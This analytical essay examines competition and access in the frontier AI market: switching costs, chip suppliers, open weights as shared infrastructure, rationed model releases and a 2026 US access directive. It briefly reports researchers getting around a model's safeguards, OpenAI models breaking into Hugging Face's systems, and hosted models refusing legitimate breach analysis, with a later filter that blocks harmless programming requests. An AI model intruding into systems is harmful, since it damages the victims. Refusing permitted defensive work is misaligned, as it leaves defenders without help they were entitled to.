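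Some suppliers also invest in the developers they supply or compete directly with them. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Amazon filing that raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists a reported commitment by Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business. It also lists a contract for Anthropic to pay xAI, which makes competing models, a reported $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year at that rate.

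A lead in models could therefore make a lot of money for chip suppliers rather than for the leader. Those suppliers aren't completely secure, since Google designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been working on theirs. But building a chip that can replace Nvidia's takes years, whereas rivals have matched a leading model within months. Market dominance based on chips is likely to last longer than one based on a slightly better model.

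### What could hold customers in place

PitchBook argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. A business that has built Claude Code into how it tests, approves and releases software can't simply swap in another model. Engineers would have to rewrite instructions and repeat safety checks, and lawyers might have to review a new contract.

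Switching costs can matter more when leads are short. Suppose a rival's new model would be worth $10,000 a month more to a business, and moving to it would cost $50,000. If the business expects its current supplier to catch up in four months, the new model would be worth only $40,000 more over that time, which is less than the cost of moving, so the business stays. If it expects the rival's lead to last a year, the new model would be worth $120,000 more, so it moves. A supplier can therefore keep its customers even if it repeatedly falls behind, as long as it catches up quickly each time.

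Sacra, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, which normally means that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year before. This shows that they liked the product or found many new uses for it, but it doesn't show that they would find it hard to leave. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers that large can afford to keep a second supplier ready and use it to bargain for lower prices.

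An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic still has to become deeply integrated into its customers' work. The quick recovery of OpenAI's business sales seems to support this view over PitchBook's view that such integration already protects Anthropic.

An assistant's memory could make it harder for a customer to switch to a competitor. After two years in an office, an assistant may have stored information about which clients are difficult, why the company dropped a product and how the director likes her reports. If this information is in ordinary notes, the customer can transfer them to a new assistant in an afternoon. But if it is in a model that the customer trained on its own data and that runs only on the developer's servers, the new assistant has to start from scratch.

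Customers are also unlikely to replace a long-running agent in the middle of a large project, since the new one would first have to work out what the old one had done and why. But they can choose again before the next project. Permissions may do more to make switching harder. An agent with access to a company's payroll, source code and customer records has passed many security reviews, and its replacement would have to pass them too. But good coding agents can do much of the technical work of moving to a competitor, so the same advances could make switching easier in other ways.

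Bundling can win customers for a model that isn't the best. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their email and office programs, which hundreds of millions of people already use. If an assistant comes at no extra charge with software that a company has to buy anyway, a separate assistant for $20 a month has to be worth at least $20 a month more to the company than the bundled one. Microsoft's 30% of spending in 2023 illustrates the power of distribution, because it sold products built on another company's model.

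Exclusive contracts can keep a good model away from customers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's contract with Microsoft's Azure had restricted it while Anthropic sold through several cloud companies (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). OpenAI is now free of that restriction and expects sales through other clouds to be a strong source of growth in 2027. Part of Anthropic's rise in early 2026 may therefore have come from its models being easier to buy.

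Other companies are making it easier to switch between models. DualEntry's *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers* describes businesses that send each task to the model with the best mix of quality, speed and price, and reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* puts OpenRouter's traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, more than twice what it handled in nearly all of 2025, as developers moved easy and medium-difficulty tasks to cheap open-weight models. Both are short commercial pieces, and neither shows how many large companies work this way. If many do, the company with the best model will keep the hardest tasks but lose much of the other work.

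### What competition authorities have found

By late 2024, competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union had identified risks in this market but had not concluded that any developer dominated it. Korinek and Vipra describe how the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry in January 2024 into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They also describe how the US Department of Justice looked into Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers use their chips more efficiently.

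Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned that companies controlling chips or data might withhold them from rivals, that companies already dominating a consumer or business market might use that position to favour their own models, and that partnerships between the largest companies might strengthen their existing power. In July 2024, the American, British and European competition authorities issued a joint statement with similar concerns.

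Most of these concerns involve the companies around the model developers more than the developers. That fits the evidence on profits, since Nvidia dominated chips far more than any company dominated models. But authorities that watch only for mergers could miss some concentration of the market. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology, which removed a competitor without a formal takeover. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

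### Data that would show tipping

A high market share can come from a better product or from a market that has tipped. The two look the same while the leader has the best model, so the best evidence comes from times when a rival overtakes it. In the choice model, the leader's share falls towards half as its quality advantage disappears, whereas in a market that has tipped, its share barely changes.

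The size of the fall would also show how much customers' tastes vary. If losing a small advantage cuts a leader's share of new sales from 99% to 50%, a slight lead in that market wins nearly all new sales, but only while it lasts. A drop from 62% to 50% would mean that many customers had other reasons for their choice.

To use this test, researchers would need monthly data on what individual customers spend with each major supplier, with cloud sales counted the same way for all suppliers. They could then follow Anthropic's customers after a strong OpenAI release, and vice versa. They would have to analyze new and existing customers separately. If new customers chose the better model while existing ones stayed with their current supplier, switching costs would be the likely reason.

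Prices would be a second test. A company with lasting market power should be able to hold or raise the price of an existing model after rivals offer an equally good one for less. Anthropic was still cutting prices and offering discounts through the third quarter of 2026.

The clearest sign that a better model was winning the market would be the leader's profit margin growing while its closest rivals lost customers and investors stopped funding their losses. Investors were still funding such losses in November 2026, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If they stopped before OpenAI could cover its costs, the number of frontier developers could fall quickly, even if OpenAI's models were only weeks behind the leader's.

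## Whether foundation models work as shared infrastructure

Any number of people can use copies of the same foundation model, but they need the owner's permission, chips to run it on and people who know how to put it to work. If everyone could use the best model, it would matter much less who had built it. Published weights tend to narrow the gaps between countries and companies, while differences in chips and know-how tend to widen them.

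### Ideas, roads and chips

The economist Paul Romer based his theory of growth on the difference between ideas and objects. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), he described a design as non-rivalrous and partly excludable. Any number of factories can follow the same design at once, although a patent or secrecy may keep some of them from doing so. If A stands for ideas and X for physical inputs such as machines and workers, then

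output(A, 2X) = 2 × output(A, X)

A company that builds a second, identical factory doubles its output without inventing anything new. In AI, the model weights are like the factory's design, and chips are among the physical inputs needed to use it. Someone with ten times as many chips can get about ten times as much work out of the same weights, so two countries can have the same model and benefit from it very unequally.

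In *Infrastructure* (2012), the legal scholar Brett Frischmann defined infrastructure by three features: many people can use it at once, at least up to a point; they want it mainly for what it lets them do; and it contributes to a wide range of goods and services. Roads and foundation models both fit this definition. But a resource can be infrastructure even if its owner turns people away, as the owner of a private toll road can.

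Frischmann argued for open access because users of infrastructure often benefit people who don't pay for it. Suppose running a model to prepare a lesson costs 1 cent, the teacher would pay up to 5 cents, and the lesson is worth 50 cents to the pupils. If the model's owner charges 10 cents, the teacher doesn't use the model, and the pupils miss a lesson worth far more than it would have cost.

The case for open access is weaker for chips. A data centre with idle chips can serve another customer for little more than the cost of electricity, but once it is full, every new request delays someone else's, so free access would only lengthen the queue.

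| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | No | Hardly, once published |
| Closed weights | No | Yes |
| Computing capacity for inference | Yes, once it is full | Yes |
| Know-how to apply a model | Not if it is written down, but skilled people can do only one job at a time | Partly |

Economists call things like open weights public goods. A good can be public in this sense without a government providing it or the law protecting access to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which restricts companies' dealings with listed organizations. Such rules could keep a bank from using a Chinese model, but they would hardly stop a hacker who had already downloaded it.

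A developer's power to exclude others affects who can sell its model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies selling access to the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and competing on price and speed. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five companies sold access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it.

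### The case for a common foundation

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes a sweeping case that models have become infrastructure. Grogan argues that developers spent billions on training without gaining a lasting advantage, because others could reproduce the results and publish the weights. He calls the knowledge this spending produced "in the end, a public good."

His main example is DeepSeek, which has published its methods. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computation. He also points out that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5 and got a better model by putting more work into post-training. If a developer can reach the frontier without the largest training run, the cost of that run won't keep rivals out.

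Grogan expects the market to resemble an electricity grid, with several suppliers, low prices and most of the benefits going to users. He notes that steel producers and grain traders made fortunes from the railways, while the companies that laid the tracks earned much less. On this view, a country that uses AI well doesn't need to build the best model.

Grogan also thinks governments should want open weights for their own security. He writes that the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use, then accepted very similar restrictions from OpenAI the next day. He concludes that the deeper problem is a supplier's power to change its terms or withdraw its service. A government with its own copy of the weights can run the model on an isolated network and adapt it to secret data without asking anyone.

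OpenAI published two models that allow this, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but by late 2026 they were more than a year old. A government that insists on full control can use only the models that developers are willing to publish.

Publicly funded models would reduce that dependence. Taxpayers would pay for training once, and everyone could then use the model for the cost of running it. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released a model of this kind, Apertus, in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3. Competing at the frontier would cost far more. If ten countries split the cost of matching Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, each would pay about $2.2 billion a year.

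Grogan's account is most convincing on how quickly knowledge spreads. His claim that the value has left the models is less convincing, since Anthropic's revenue grew enormously after he wrote. He also says that the cost of inference is approaching zero, but demand has grown so fast that Anthropic was still short of chips in late 2026.

One of his own examples also shows how shared infrastructure can widen a gap. Standard Oil shipped so much oil that it could negotiate lower rates than its competitors paid on the same railways, and it used this advantage to ruin those competitors. A large AI customer that gets discounts and guaranteed capacity could gain a similar advantage over a small one that uses the same model.

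### One model, two economies

Even access on equal terms doesn't guarantee that a gap will narrow. Suppose one economy produces 100 and another produces 10, and both get the same model on the same day.

| What the model does | Large economy | Small economy | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Doubles output in both | 200 | 20 | 10 | 180 |
| Adds 50 to each | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 90 |
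| Returns five times what each spends on inference, if each spends 10% of its output | 140 | 14 | 10 | 126 |
| Doubles output in the large economy, adds 20% in the small one | 200 | 12 | 16.7 | 188 |

If a model doubles output in two economies, one a tenth the size of the other, their relative sizes stay the same but the difference between them doubles. A model has roughly this effect if it makes existing engineers, factories and offices more productive, because the larger economy has more of them.

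If the model adds 50 to an economy of 100 and 50 to an economy of 10, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 2.5. This is hard to imagine for whole economies, since the smaller one would have to grow sixfold, but easier to imagine for a single service. A model that gives good medical advice would add much more in a country with few doctors than in one where most people can see a doctor within a day.

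The fourth row shows what happens when inference costs money. The large economy spends 10, gets back 50 and ends up with 140, while the small one spends 1, gets back 5 and ends up with 14. The model is equally good for both, but the small economy can afford only a tenth as much use, so the ratio between them stays at 10.

In the last row, the small economy lacks the people or electricity to make full use of the model. It is still better off than it would be without the model, but the large economy goes from ten times its size to almost 17 times, which matters for the balance of power.

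### Rationing the best models

In 2026, the leading American companies restricted access to some of their most capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes how the company released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group for defensive cybersecurity. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in credits to cover much of the use.

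Anthropic began its restricted release of Claude Mythos in early April, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, and later invited about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. That probably still left out most of the world, and organisations that weren't invited couldn't buy access.

On June 9, however, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this came less than three months after the company had considered such a model too disruptive for general release.

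By November, the public had access to nearly the same AI capabilities as vetted organisations, except in a few dangerous fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The price of the restricted model had also fallen by about two-thirds since April, to $8 and $40. The restrictions had the most effect in cybersecurity and biology, which may also be the fields where a few months' head start is most important.

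These cases involve models that the company had announced. Outsiders couldn't use the unreleased models behind the cryptography discoveries of 2026, even if they passed a security check. Anthropic has also promised the US government early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This access is mainly for testing the models' safeguards, but it also lets one government see the models before others do.

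### Nineteen days in June

An owner may also have to withdraw a model after releasing it. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that citizens of allied countries weren't exempt.

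Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, people could still get the capability that had caused the concern from other models. But Anthropic had an interest in getting the order lifted, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government hadn't published the order.

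The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day with a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless programming requests and passes them to an older model. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI around the same time to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

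The direct damage was probably small, because customers had used the models for only three days before losing them for 19, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. A company that had run its customer service on Fable for two years would have been harmed much more. For foreign governments, the more important lesson was that Washington could cut off an ally's access to an American model in an afternoon.

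### A breach that American models wouldn't investigate

An owner can also leave a customer's account open and refuse particular requests. This happened to Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attacker had done and which passwords it had taken.

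Hugging Face first tried leading models rented from their developers. The analysis meant sending these models large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Open Source For You (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as models that refused such work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

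OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, which will help in future emergencies but came too late for this one.

This is good evidence that open weights can be useful when closed models are not, though it is a single case and Hugging Face benefits when people use open models. Its chief executive has argued publicly that open models are winning, which TNW calls an interested view. The disclosure is more cautious, saying that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to have a model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack.

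The case also shows that defenders need hardware and expertise to use open weights. Hugging Face had chips to run a large model and engineers who knew how to use it. A reader who commented on the disclosure asked whether a smaller victim without such hardware could do the same. Attackers can also download the weights, so publishing a model may do little to change the balance between them and defenders.

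### Unused savings of $25 billion

Nagle and Yue found that customers often choose closed models even when open-weight models are better and cheaper, which counts against the idea that open weights work as shared infrastructure. In the summer of 2025, the open-weight model Qwen 235B scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet OpenRouter's customers used it far more.

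To estimate the savings that customers were missing, Nagle and Yue took each closed model in each week from June to August 2025. They looked for an open model that had a higher benchmark score and a lower price. Where they found one, they calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The median result was 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter. They then applied this percentage to an estimate of the whole market:

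70.6% × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion a year

The savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion with other estimates of the market and other ways of choosing the replacement. These figures leave out chatbot subscriptions and depend on OpenRouter's customers being typical, which they probably aren't.

The larger uncertainty is whether customers would have been better off. Nagle and Yue compared only prices and benchmark scores, which leave out other reasons for choosing a closed model, such as trust in the supplier or a wish to avoid Chinese models. The $24.8 billion could therefore measure what these things are worth to customers, as Nagle and Yue suggest, rather than money wasted. Some customers could also have saved money by switching to a cheaper closed model.

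Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models were saving their users. If open models had disappeared and their users had switched to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. This saving is at most about a twentieth of the possible benefit. The estimate leaves out the pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones and the value of open models as a base for other developers' work.

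Support companies might close some of the gap between what is available and what customers use. Nagle, who also advises the Linux Foundation, compares companies that rent out open models to Red Hat, according to MIT Sloan. Red Hat sells support and training for the free operating system Linux, so its customers don't have to solve every problem themselves. But a company that needs such help has to pay for it on top of whatever it pays for the weights.

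### Countries that build no frontier models

A country without a frontier developer has four main ways to get a capable model.

| Choice | What the country needs | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | Money and permission | The developer or its government |
| Rent an open-weight model that runs abroad | Money | The data centre's owner or its government |
| Run an open-weight model at home | Chips, electricity and engineers | Nobody for the existing version, but chip suppliers could stop it from expanding |
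| Train its own model | Many more chips, researchers and a large budget | Chip suppliers |

Europe is better placed than most regions but still has difficulty. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts European developers six to 12 months behind the frontier and warns that Europe may have to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI systems and falling behind economically and strategically. Open weights make the choice less stark. If the European lag hasn't changed, a European government could get a better model by downloading a Chinese one than by buying from a European company. It would then control its own copy but depend on Chinese developers for the next version.

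The owner of an open-weight model may not publish the next version. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to a model's owner. They conclude that owners publish mainly for longer-term reasons. For example, a company may publish because it wants developers to build on its models, and could lose interest in publishing once they do. If the best open-weight models are three months behind the frontier and their owners stop publishing, countries that rely on them will be 15 months behind a year later.

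Open weights can still protect a country that mostly uses closed models. Suppose a hospital system gets benefits worth 110 a year from the best closed model and 100 from the best open one. Losing the closed model without warning would cost it 30. If it spends 2 a year on keeping an open model tested and ready, losing the closed one costs only 5. The value of each choice then depends on p, the chance of losing access in a given year:

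closed model only = 110 − 30p

closed model with an open one in reserve = 108 − 5p

The reserve is worth paying for if p is above 8%. With these numbers, the hospitals should never use the open model alone, because the closed model with a reserve would be worth 103 even if they lost access every year. An open model can therefore be valuable even if nobody uses it, and the owner of the closed model has less power over a customer who can leave.

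Small countries can't easily demand better terms. Grogan compares AI companies to electric utilities, which can't cut off a lawful customer for making something they disapprove of. But utilities obey that rule because the government where they operate enforces it. The United States can threaten to force an American company to supply it, whereas Kenya or Portugal has little power over a company in San Francisco. Such countries would need a contract or treaty that Washington also respected, and the June order didn't spare American allies.

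### Who has the chips

Running a large model takes much more hardware than most organisations own. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, about 42 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. It needs at least nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold its parameters. It uses only 37 billion of them per token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different ones.

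Negele and colleagues put Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5%, while Elbaum puts the United States at about 75% and China at about 15%. The sources may count differently, but together their figures suggest that the United States has roughly 20 times as much AI computing power per person as the European Union.

Europeans rent chips in American data centres every day, so a country doesn't need to host chips to use them. This works well as long as there is enough capacity and the American government allows it. In a shortage or a crisis, the country that hosts the chips can decide who uses them first.

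Other measures show the same imbalance between the United States and China, though less precisely. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Dotterrer counts over 4,000 American data centres and roughly 400 Chinese ones, and writes that the largest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The number of data centres is a poor measure of the chips inside them. But China has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States and is adding to it 15 times as fast. This matters little while China is short of chips, but it could become a large advantage if China gets more of them.

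Access to chips also depends on politics. In December 2025, the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

Dotterrer also reports that abilities found only in frontier models become available on consumer hardware within 12 months. So a country with few chips can run something like last year's best model, though not for as many users. This is enough for much office work and teaching, but it is much less useful against a rival that can run a million copies of this year's model.

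### What could change the balance

Open weights narrow the gaps as long as developers keep publishing recent ones. The best indicator is how far the strongest open-weight model lags behind the best closed model over the next few generations, especially if Chinese developers catch up with American ones. A company gives away little by publishing its weights while it is behind, but has more reason to withhold them once it is ahead.

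Closed weights can have either effect. A developer that sells its best model everywhere on the day it is ready lets every country that can pay start from the same point. Long delays, or delays that are longer for foreigners, widen the gap between the developer's country and the rest. Developers could publish how long each model was in use inside the company, with vetted partners and in each country before everyone could buy it. If these delays shrank to a few weeks, restricted access would matter much less.

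Computing capacity is the layer most likely to widen gaps, because it is scarce and unevenly distributed, and whoever has more of it gets more out of every new model. That would change if chips became plentiful enough for small buyers to pay the same price as large ones, even during a surge in demand. The next shortage would test whether that had happened. If prices rose for everyone, poor countries would use less AI, but if suppliers served domestic customers first, even rich countries without data centres would have to wait.

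Know-how widens the gaps for now, but AI could change this layer more than any other. If agents can do the work of adopting AI, much of the know-how will be in the model weights and as easy to copy as the weights are. Countries with few experts would then gain the most, provided they had the chips to run the agents.

To test how close foundation models are to working as shared infrastructure, researchers could give similar firms in rich and poor countries the same model, agents and inference budget, and measure their output for a year. A larger percentage gain in the poor countries would mean that the model was making up for missing expertise. If the firms in rich countries gained more, equal access to the model and chips would not be enough to narrow the gap.
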